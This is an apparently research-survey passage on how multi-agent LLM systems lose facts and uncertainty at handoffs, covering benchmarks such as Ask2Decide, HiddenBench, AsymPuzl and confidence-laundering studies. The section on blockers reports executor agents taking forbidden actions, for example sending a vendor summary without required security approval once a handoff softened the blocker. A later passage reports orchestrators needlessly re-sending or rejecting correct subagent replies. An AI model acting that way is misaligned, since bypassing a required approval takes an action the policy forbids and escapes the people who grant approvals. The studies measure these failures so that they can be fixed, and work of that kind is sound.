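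How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear instructions, while the other three harnesses averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw but only 3.0% with the OpenClaw harness. Its training was the same in both cases, so training alone cannot explain why an agent stays silent. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, asked in no more than 10% of runs with any harness.

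### Questions that miss the important facts

An agent that does ask may ask about the wrong thing. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a request and some out-of-date records. A language model plays a human operator who knows several facts about the day that are missing from the records. The researchers based the simulation on 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator.

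In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's deadline has also changed, to 10:40, but this doesn't affect the best plan. Tang and colleagues call such a matching but irrelevant fact a twin. An agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn the important facts more often than it learns their twins.

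To decide which facts matter, the researchers used optimization software. A plan's loss ℓ is 0 if it is the best possible plan and 1 if nobody could carry it out. The value of knowing a fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks without it:

Δ = minₓ max{ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)}

Here x is a plan, ℓ₀ is its loss if the fact does not hold, and ℓ₁ is its loss if it does. Suppose plan A is ideal without an early deadline and impossible with one, while plan B is ideal with the deadline and 20% too expensive without it. The worst-case loss is 1 for plan A and 0.2 for plan B, so Δ is 0.2. If one plan is ideal either way, Δ is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask.

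The value of a question can change as the agent learns other things. For an agent that knows only the records, vehicle 1's return time has a value of 0.353, but only 0.007 once the agent knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has no value on its own but a value of 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. An agent that chooses all its questions at the start could easily leave out the ride limit.

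Each model submitted a first plan after asking its questions. In a separate condition, it received every fact at the outset.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Average loss after asking | Average loss with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
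| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three models learned 39% to 52% of the important facts before submitting a plan, but they also learned 32% to 41% of the twins. In 17 larger tasks, the difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and learned only 37% of the important facts.

Ask2Decide is harder than many real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. Asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing, whereas an orchestrator that received this question from a subagent could send the rest of the user's brief. The low figures therefore show that agents are poor at choosing a few specific questions, but a broad question might still work well in a team.

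Feedback can also hide poor questioning. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two rejections. An agent learns from a rejection that something is missing, and often which part of its plan failed. In a chain of agents, it may never get this feedback, because the first version may be accepted.

### Hidden profiles

In a team, another agent may have the missing fact without knowing that anyone needs it. Social psychologists study this situation with hidden profiles, a design that Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. The facts that every member has favor a wrong option, but the facts that only one member has reveal the right option when the group combines them. Members do not know which of their facts the others lack.

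Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the design for LLM agents. In one of their tasks, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge. They know that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails, although there is also a driveway. West City and East Town therefore look better. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

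| Agent | Fact that only this agent has |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the last two suggest that the truck is blocking the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. Some of these facts seem harmless on their own. Agent 1 might even take its fact as good news, since the bridge is still above the water, so it has little reason to mention it, and the others don't know there is anything to ask about. Cemri and colleagues list withholding information and failing to ask as separate failures, but here, when one agent withholds a fact, the others are less likely to ask about it.

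### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. They wrote three themselves and adapted five from studies of people. They then had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own.

They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. After discussion, agents in teams chose the correct option 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Weak reasoning doesn't explain most of the gap, because the same models could usually find the answer when they had the facts.

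The models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents performed best in teams, but they were right 67.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 98.1% when they had all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy. Models that were larger or reasoned better individually did not consistently do better in teams.

Groups of people also do badly on these tasks. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues wrote, people were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% when given all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

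The researchers selected tasks in which the shared facts mislead, so the 30.1% is not an estimate of how often ordinary teams fail. In everyday work, the shared facts often lead to the right answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may differ for current ones.

### More discussion, different prompts and larger teams

Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and their three original tasks to see whether simple changes would help.

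| Change | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of discussion | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Telling agents that their information differs | 36.7% |
| Telling agents to share all their information | 46.7% |

Accuracy was highest at 15 rounds and lower at 20, but the margins of error are 3 to 10 percentage points, so this peak may be due to chance. Even the best result is far below the 73.3% that single agents reached with all the facts. Longer discussion can also strengthen a wrong consensus. Agents prompted to be cooperative reached 20.0% to 24.2%, about the same as in ordinary discussion.

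Telling agents that their information differed worked better than any request for cooperation, which suggests that agents stay silent partly because they assume everyone has read the same material. Telling agents to share everything worked even better, but more than half of the final choices were still wrong.

Larger teams generally did worse, although teams of six did better than teams of five. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points, to 51.4%, in teams of three, but by only 0.6 points, to 2.3%, in teams of seven. Li and colleagues used different tasks for different team sizes, with only five tasks for each size above four, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the decline.

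The researchers also told some agents to argue against the others. A single dissenter in a team of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Dissent can break up an early agreement, but it can also disrupt a team that is already sharing its facts well.

### Locating the fault

A team could fail because its agents don't mention their facts or because they can't combine the facts they hear. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues ran further trials on 18 of the tasks. In the first, the software added everything an agent knew to its opening message. In the second, after every round, an extra agent summarized what the others had disclosed.

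They also tested a short protocol that lets agents choose which facts to share, without telling them that their information differs. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
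|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | not tested |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | not tested |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so the agents can use the facts once they receive them. The main fault is that agents never mention the facts. This fits the small gain GPT-4.1 got from a secretary, which can only summarize what agents have already said. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much more, which suggests that its agents mentioned useful facts but lost track of them, or that the summaries prompted them to say more.

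The gains look larger than they would across the whole benchmark because the starting scores are unusually low. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on all 65 tasks. With the protocol, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.7%, which is a smaller improvement when measured against 55.0%.

It is also unclear which part of the protocol helps. The evacuation task contains 11 facts. Four agents sharing up to two facts each per round can mention as many as 16 over two rounds, so a team that avoids repetition can disclose everything. In that case, the protocol might work mainly as a gentler form of forced disclosure. Dissent alone harmed Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance in the earlier trial, which also suggests that sharing facts is the more useful part. The protocol might help less in larger tasks, where agents hold far more facts than they can list.

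### When agents can see what is missing

Some models of the same generation share information very well in a simpler setting. In *AsymPuzl*, Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025) gave two agents different information about the same puzzle. One agent saw only the position and shape of each piece, and the other saw only the shape and color. Because both saw the shapes, they could solve a puzzle of any size in two turns if each sent everything it knew. The researchers allowed two turns per piece.

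| Model | Puzzles with five pieces solved without feedback |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Claude 4.0 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 shared all their information at once and solved every puzzle, including those with 20 pieces. Most other models sent one piece of information at a time, and the two weakest tended to ignore their partner's messages. A single agent with all the information usually solved the puzzle easily, so communication caused most of the difficulty.

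Feedback helped some teams and hurt others. Claude 3.5 solved 86.7% of the puzzles when each agent learned which of its own positions were wrong, but only 36.7% when each agent also learned which of its partner's positions were wrong. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the partner feedback was too much information without context, because an agent could not see the attempt it described.

GPT-5 scored perfectly here, but versions of it did poorly in teams on HiddenBench. A plausible reason is that the puzzle marks the missing colors and positions as unknown, while an evacuation agent reads what seems to be a complete briefing. The puzzle also has few facts, and all of them matter. If marking the gaps made the difference, a blank field labelled "currency" would have helped the researcher in the sales-figure example more than a general instruction to communicate well. But the two experiments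 differ in other ways, including team size and how much reasoning the models did, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

### What agents write to one another

Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, studied the content of ordinary messages between agents. They ran five kinds of three-agent team for up to three rounds on mathematics, general questions and code. Every agent used one of two Qwen2.5 models, and the runs produced 41,330 traces. They read a sample, adding categories until no new ones appeared, and then had GPT-4o label every trace. Its labels matched human ones 92% of the time.

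They found five kinds of content: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer has not changed. No category covers doubt or requests for information. Agents may still have expressed doubt or asked for information, because each passage received only one label, and an expression of doubt could count as verification. Every agent also received the full question, so they had less need to ask each other for facts than agents with separate files would.

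Most messages contained reasoning, and in most teams nearly all messages contained an answer. Verification was much less common, and its frequency depended on how the agents were arranged. It appeared in 30% to 44% of messages in debates, but in at most 1.2% of messages in chains of agents without assigned roles.

Chun and Ahmed then masked one kind of content at a time and reran the tasks. They conclude that removing reasoning or verification significantly harms performance, but their averages support this only weakly. Removing reasoning changed average accuracy by less than 2% in most combinations of model and task type, and removing verification raised the average more often than it lowered it. Removing answers raised the average in every combination, perhaps because agents could no longer copy a wrong answer from another agent. Individual results vary so much that they are hard to interpret.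 One reported gain of 70.42% starts from an accuracy of 34.88%, so it cannot be in percentage points.

They also tried a rule that every message must include reasoning and verification. Messages from agents after the first also had to refer to earlier work. If anything was missing, the system sent the message back, up to three times. In the best case, the agents then solved about 86% of the tasks that had failed only after masking. Among tasks that had failed both with and without masking, average recovery ranged from 4% to 30%. Because the trial covered only failed tasks, it doesn't show how often the rule would spoil a correct answer. Some of the tasks would also probably have succeeded on any second attempt. The rule did not require agents to state what they were unsure of or what they still needed to know.

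## How doubt is lost when work passes from one agent to another

An agent may have good reason to doubt its output and still send a message that shows no sign of doubt. Many messages between agents are tool calls, search queries or filled-in forms, which have room for a decision but not for the alternatives that the agent nearly chose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent that has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it strongly prefers the first query, and in the other it barely prefers it:

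| | Firm decision | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of query 1 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Probability of query 2 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Probability of query 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Entropy before sending | 0.33 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Query sent | Query 1 | Query 1 |

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. The near-tie's entropy is close to 1.585 bits, the maximum for three options. The search tool receives the same query text in both cases.

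Shi and colleagues describe the interface between two agents as a function Φ that turns the sender's probabilities π into a single message y. Information is lost because different probabilities can lead to the same message:

π₁ ≠ π₂, but Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) = y

They call this interface collapse. In the sales-figure example, the researcher with the poor scan sends "60 million euros, 2025" whether it is 95% sure or 51% sure, and the analyst cannot tell which.

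### Inheriting doubt or estimating it again

The receiving agent learns of the sender's doubt if some record of it comes with the message. Otherwise, it has to estimate the risk from what it can see. If a firm decision π₁ and a near-tie π₂ produce the same message, so that Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), any estimate based only on the message will be the same for both, however capable the receiver is.

The argument applies only to what the message contains. A receiver with its own sources can check a figure and may find an error that the sender never suspected. But unless the sender passes on its doubt, the receiver doesn't know which messages to check. If the sender almost gave a different answer in 10 of 100 messages, a receiver that is told which 10 can check just those. A receiver that sees no sign of doubt in any of them would have to check all 100 to be sure of covering the same 10.

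*Lost in Communication* tests whether a subagent's uncertainty can be detected by measuring the uncertainty of the orchestrator that relays its answer. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models on tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating sizes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed, so changes in wording can't explain the result. The paper calls this weakening of the signal "vanishing uncertainty".

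A likely reason is that the orchestrator only has to repeat text already in its context window. If the subagent guessed "60 million euros", the orchestrator can still assign those words a high probability when it repeats them. A score for the orchestrator's output then reflects how easy the reply was to repeat.

Noise in the estimators may account for part of the weak correlation, though. If half the variation in each measure were independent noise, the correlation would be only 0.5 even if the underlying uncertainty were identical. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these estimators on the last agent alone than evidence of how much doubt is lost at a handoff.

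### Confidence laundering

Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a downstream agent trusts a fragile decision too much because it arrives in a finished form. A complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if somebody has checked it.

One of their examples is a question about where the composer of the *Dark Knight* soundtrack was born. The search results may name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the agent's summary says only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next agent has no reason to ask which composer the user meant. The search results give some support to each statement in the summary, but the summary omits the ambiguity.

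Downstream agents were less overconfident when the upstream agent signaled uncertainty than when it didn't, in every model the researchers tested. This shows that downstream agents respond to such signals, but an agent that became less confident after any warning would show the same reduction. To be useful, a signal must lower confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones.

A further experiment tested how much of the sender's uncertainty different kinds of message preserve. The sender was Qwen-1.5B, a small model, which answered questions from HotpotQA with the help of web search. These questions usually require facts from more than one source. The researchers ran each question 20 times and calculated the semantic entropy of the answers. They labelled questions with widely scattered answers as high-uncertainty and the rest as low-uncertainty. A downstream predictor then had to recover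 the label from one of four kinds of handoff:

| What the receiver gets | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone preserved a little information, since its AUROC was above 0.5. The written description gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the internal data gave, and the single score gave about a fifth.

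The accuracy column is less informative than AUROC because most of the test questions may have the same label. In a related analysis of 600 questions, Shi and colleagues labelled 79% as high-uncertainty. If the labels in this test had the same balance, a predictor that always answered "high" would be as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the single score. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures how well a predictor ranks high-uncertainty questions above low-uncertainty ones.

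The same analysis shows that a receiver can't judge the sender's doubt from the question's difficulty alone. Uncertainty was high on 78% of the questions that HotpotQA classes as easy, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones.

### Passing on part of the model's internal state

The internal data in the last row came from hidden states, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes while producing its next token. Shi and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the uncertainty label from these numbers. The probes worked better on later layers. The researchers call the relevant part of the hidden states "latent uncertainty" and propose attaching it to the message.

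They describe three ways to pass the sender's uncertainty to the receiver. The simplest uses a probe to turn the sender's hidden state into a risk score, which any receiver can read but is again a single number. Another encodes the uncertainty in a few soft-prompt vectors, which the receiving model processes as if they were extra tokens at the end of its input. The fullest version passes on some of the sender's activations or its key-value cache, the stored calculations that a model reuses as it generates text.

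Shi and colleagues object to a single score because it merges doubts that call for different responses. A score of 0.6 on the soundtrack answer would not show that there was a second composer, or whether the next agent should ask the user or search again. This is a good argument, but their experiment doesn't test it. The predictor had to recover one high-or-low label, which they derived from a single number, the semantic entropy. Sending that number would have given a perfect AUROC. The tested score's AUROC of 0.667 therefore shows a weakness of that score, not of single scores in general. Testing the argument would require measuring whether receivers choose the right response, such as asking for clarification instead of searching again.

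The label also describes how much the answers vary, not whether they are correct. The experiment used one small model, which the researchers chose because its uncertainty varied visibly from question to question.

Internal-state messages also have practical drawbacks. The developer needs access to the inside of the sending model, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. A Claude model can't readily interpret hidden states from a Qwen model, so teams that mix models would need a way to translate them. People can't read these messages either, which makes a failed run harder to investigate. Shi and colleagues accept these limitations and recommend adding a readable summary where people need to inspect the handoff. They also consider scores and written explanations useful when the risk is simple or easy to put into words.

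A structured report is one readable alternative. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents send the orchestrator their state (progress, uncertainty and anything blocking them), a request for a change, and evidence from their tools. The paper tests versions with one part removed on GAIA2, a benchmark for agents, averaging two runs for each. Every removal lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. An orchestrator apparently needs to see why a subagent is unsure before it can decide what to do, although two runs are few for ranking the parts.

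### When a stated requirement becomes a caveat

Writing a problem down does not guarantee that the next agent will act on it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies blockers, which are conditions that forbid an action until somebody resolves them. In one task, a user wants to send a vendor a summary before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. A reviewer reports this correctly. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor, the agent that carries out the work, acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

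A blocker here has four parts: an instruction to stop, the missing prerequisite, the person or body that can supply it, and a safe alternative in the meantime. The researchers ran 1,296 trials on invented business tasks with six model configurations. In every trial, the reviewer had correctly identified the blocker. A separate model call then wrote the handoff, and another, the executor, chose an action after seeing the handoff but not the full policy.

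They recorded three outcomes. Preservation means that the handoff still makes the action depend on resolving the blocker. Deactivation means that the handoff has weakened or lost the blocker, for example by presenting it as a caveat or omitting a necessary part. A forbidden action is a choice by the executor that the original policy rules out. These are the results for some of the handoffs:

| Type of handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
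|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Summary that keeps the fixed fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Deadline put before the blocker | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Similar past case used as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Existing plan put before the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
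| Summary of a summary, over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarizing damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. When Sun and colleagues looked at summaries separately, a light summary deactivated 25% of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions, so checking only the final actions would have missed the damage.

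These percentages don't show how often blockers fail in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately created each kind of handoff, and they simulated repeated summarizing in a single model response. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and that caveats were no reason to stop, which makes forbidden actions more likely. The results do show that detecting a blocker correctly upstream is not enough to prevent forbidden actions, because the task and permissions were the same when the blocker was passed on unchanged.

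Across all types of handoff, deactivation also varied widely by model, from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning did not reliably lower the rate. In a smaller set of trials, GPT-5.4 deactivated 2.9% of blockers without it and 17.6% with it.

To see what would restore a blocker's effect, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, almost all of them damaged, and ran each one twice under several conditions:

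| Change | Executor recognizes the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Add all four parts of the blocker | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Add everything except the instruction to stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Leave the handoff alone but prompt the executor to check authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Prompting the executor improved its actions almost as much as repairing the handoff did. But the prompt left the handoff damaged, so any later agent that used it without the prompt could make the same mistake.

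In a separate trial, the researchers added only one part of the blocker at a time to new handoffs. With nothing added, executors chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Stating the missing prerequisite lowered this only to 73.4%, while adding the instruction to stop lowered it to zero. The executors evidently needed to know what the missing approval meant for their next step.

The same may be true of doubts about facts, although the experiment covered only permissions. In the sales-figure example, a note that the year is unconfirmed might become a footnote in the analyst's forecast. An instruction such as "Do not use this figure until the planner confirms the year" would be harder to treat as background.

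### Unsupported details in delegated queries

Doubt can also be lost when an orchestrator delegates work to a subagent. When the orchestrator rewrites a user's request as an assignment, it may add a detail it has only assumed. The subagent can't tell the assumption from the user's own words.

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested this with questions about the release years of books and products, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, and economic growth rates. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model. Some of the facts dated from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which their training data contains little or nothing, and others were more recent. A single agent could search the web itself. In the delegated versions, only subagents could search, and the orchestrator saw their final replies but not their search results.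 The table gives average accuracy:

| Arrangement | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Delegation did little harm when the orchestrator was likely to know the subject already, but more when the subject was new. The book questions suggest this is because the orchestrator added wrong details to its queries. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 specified the medium, such as "novel" or "film", in up to 98% of its queries about older books. When it added the medium, the medium was correct 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for recent ones.

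When a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told a subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent replied 2015, which was right for the song but wrong for the book. Even a perfectly calibrated subagent would have reported high confidence, because the mistake was in the assignment.

Evidence doesn't always correct such an assumption. GPT-5 asked another subagent about a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is in fact a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel appeared three times in the search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that as its answer.

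Single agents also added false details to their searches, though less often. They were better placed to recover because the original request, their assumptions and the search results shared one context window. Forbidding all added details could do harm, since correct ones help a subagent tell apart works with the same title. For example, adding the author's name, Kristen Ashley, helped a subagent find the right book called *Sebring*. Marking which details came from the user and which the orchestrator assumed would keep that benefit, though Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

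Information about failed searches was lost in the other direction, from subagent to orchestrator. Websites often refused the agents access, and on the affected items single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the error and can try another site, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent mentions it, and otherwise may send the next subagent to the same blocked page. The affected items may have differed between arrangements, so lost error messages may explain only part of the difference.

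The researchers then told subagents to report any pages they could not open. On prompts about recent economic growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 43% to 51% when delegation was optional and from 35% to 44% when it was forced. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 70% to 62% when delegation was optional and from 73% to 64% when it was forced. Each figure is based on only 30 prompts, and most of these changes are within the margins of error of the original scores. Even with the reports, GPT-5 was far below the 89% it reached as a single agent. Sending the orchestrator the subagents' full records would preserve more information but also fill its context window, which delegation is meant to avoid.

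Losing information about reliability can also make an orchestrator too cautious. Orchestrators sent the same task out again after 6.4% of correct replies about older facts and 8.8% of correct replies about recent ones. Occasionally they rejected a correct reply outright, as when gpt-oss-120b chose its own wrong date for a book over the subagent's correct one.

### Estimating uncertainty from the whole run

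If agents' messages leave out their doubts, a monitoring program can try to reconstruct them from the record of the run. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for teams whose agents revise their answers after reading each other's. The method treats the run as a graph, with a node for each agent's response in each round and an arrow from each response to the later ones that used it.

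Each node starts with a raw confidence c, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to its whole response. This is always negative, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. UMAS also keeps a running confidence C for each agent. When agent i revises its answer after reading agent j, the method compares their running confidences from the previous round:

s = (Cⱼ − Cᵢ) / Cᵢ

Because Cᵢ is negative, s is below zero if agent j was the more confident of the two. The next step turns s into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), averages this over all the agents that i has read, and subtracts the average from 1. The result is a trust weight w, which determines how much the new response changes the agent's running confidence:

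new Cᵢ = (1 − w) · old Cᵢ + w · cᵢ

Suppose an agent has a running confidence of −40 and writes a revised answer with a raw confidence of −10. The revision looks much more certain, but UMAS gives it less credit if it followed advice from a doubtful peer:

| | Confident peer | Doubtful peer |
|---|---|---|
| Peer's running confidence | −20 | −80 |
| Comparison score s | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Trust weight w | 0.62 | 0.27 |
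| Agent's new running confidence | −21.3 | −31.9 |

The formula also limits how far one revision can erase earlier doubt. Since s equals Cⱼ/Cᵢ − 1 and both confidences are negative, s is always above −1. This keeps w below about 0.73, so at least about 27% of the old estimate remains after each round. The uncertainty of the whole run is the negative of the average running confidence over all nodes.

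The tests of UMAS covered two team designs and five sets of questions in mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The middle row is for a version that averages the raw confidence of every response without the trust weights.

| Method | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final output only | 0.627 | 0.615 |
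| Average over all responses | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| UMAS | 0.749 | 0.740 |

Most of the improvement comes from including the earlier responses, and the trust weights add less. This supports the idea that a team's final output loses evidence of doubt that was present earlier in the run. However, UMAS scored slightly lower than the final output alone (0.570 versus 0.584) for Llama 4 Scout on programming tasks in one team design.

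UMAS can recover doubt that appeared in an earlier agent's token probabilities, even if the agent's message didn't express it. It needs no extra model calls, but it does need access to those probabilities. It cannot recover doubt that never affected them. If the researcher in the sales-figure example confidently copies the 2024 figure because nobody specified a year, every node may look certain. Li, Duan and colleagues call their comparison of peers a heuristic, not a truth detector, because a confident peer can be wrong.

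The confidence scores also tend to be lower for longer responses. This may matter little in a debate, where agents answer the same question in similar ways, but in a chain it would be hard to compare the score for a planner's long brief with the score for a researcher's one-line reply. The final score describes the whole run, so a developer can learn from it that the result is doubtful, but not which handoff to repair or what question would have helped.

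Other methods try to act during the run. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) estimates the chance of error for each intermediate output as the team produces it. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses semantic uncertainty to decide what the orchestrator does next. In software teams, *UA-ChatDev* (2026) calculates uncertainty from token probabilities between stages of development. It can then look up relevant information before an uncertain design or piece of code reaches the next agent. This could resolve doubt about how a programming library works, but not about what the user wanted, unless somebody had written that down.

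## Sending a confidence figure with each answer

The most direct way for an agent to pass on its uncertainty is to send a confidence figure with its answer, such as "60 million euros, confidence 0.7". The figure is useful if it matches how often the sender is right and if the receiving agent acts on it. Early systems had trouble with both, but newer ones train agents to give more accurate figures and to use the ones they receive.

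### What a receiver does with a bare answer

Without a confidence figure, an agent has to judge another agent's answer by its content. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, counted how often agents do this successfully. Two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions separately, then each read the other's reasoning and chose again.

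| Subject | Model | Correct before | Correct after | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Phi-3 | 60.3% | 93.1% | 20 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | Gemma-2 | 87.9% | 93.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning | Phi-3 | 94.5% | 98.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Machine learning | Gemma-2 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Networking | Phi-3 | 83.7% | 91.8% | 11 | 3 |
| Networking | Gemma-2 | 90.8% | 89.8% | 5 | 6 |

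In total, the exchange corrected 51 errors and caused 16. The percentages imply sets of 58, 110 and 98 questions, so the models corrected about 77% of their wrong answers and changed about 3% of their right answers to wrong ones. The 3% matters because most initial answers were right. On networking, Gemma-2 started with 9 wrong answers and 89 right ones. It corrected 5 of the 9 but got 6 of the 89 wrong after the exchange, so it ended with one fewer right answer. The question sets are small and the models old, so current agents may have quite different rates.

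*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more controlled test, which changed only the upstream message and kept the receiver's question and evidence the same. It used five benchmarks and five receiving models. In 2,667 cases, the receiver could answer correctly from its own evidence. When it also saw the message, it answered 297 of them (11.1%) wrongly, and in the worst combination of model and benchmark the rate was 32%. In 77 of 82 such failures examined, the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer. Messages also corrected many answers that would have been wrong. For receivers with their own evidence, the two effects nearly cancelled out, with an average change of −0.6 percentage points.

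Telling the receiver to be careful doesn't solve this. The prompt in *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) tells a receiver to change its answer only if it finds a concrete error or better evidence, but Gong and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to put evidence first did not reduce the harm. Labelling the message as unverified didn't reduce it either, and neither did letting the receiver answer alone before reading the message. A warning that gave the location of the error helped most, and a general warning helped less.

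A system could instead delete messages that are probably wrong. Suppose that deleting a wrong message gains a points of accuracy and deleting a right one costs b points. Deletion then pays only if the share of deleted messages that really are wrong exceeds

b / (a + b)

On a benchmark of database queries, a was 10.9 and b about 20.7, so the threshold is about 66%. On a set of factual questions, a was 1.7 and b about 25.4, which raises the threshold to 94%. Few confidence figures are that precise. A receiver that merely checks doubtful messages can use a less precise figure, because an unnecessary check usually does less harm than losing a right answer. Even wrong messages can be worth reading. In 22 cases, a wrong answer from the Kimi K2.6 model helped the receiver, and in 86% of them the model's reasoning contained the right answer.

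### Confidence figures in votes and debates

Researchers first tried confidence figures in debates, where several agents answer the same question and then revise. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each write an answer, an explanation and a confidence from 0 to 1. The agents saw one another's figures before revising, and a weighted vote decided the team's answer.

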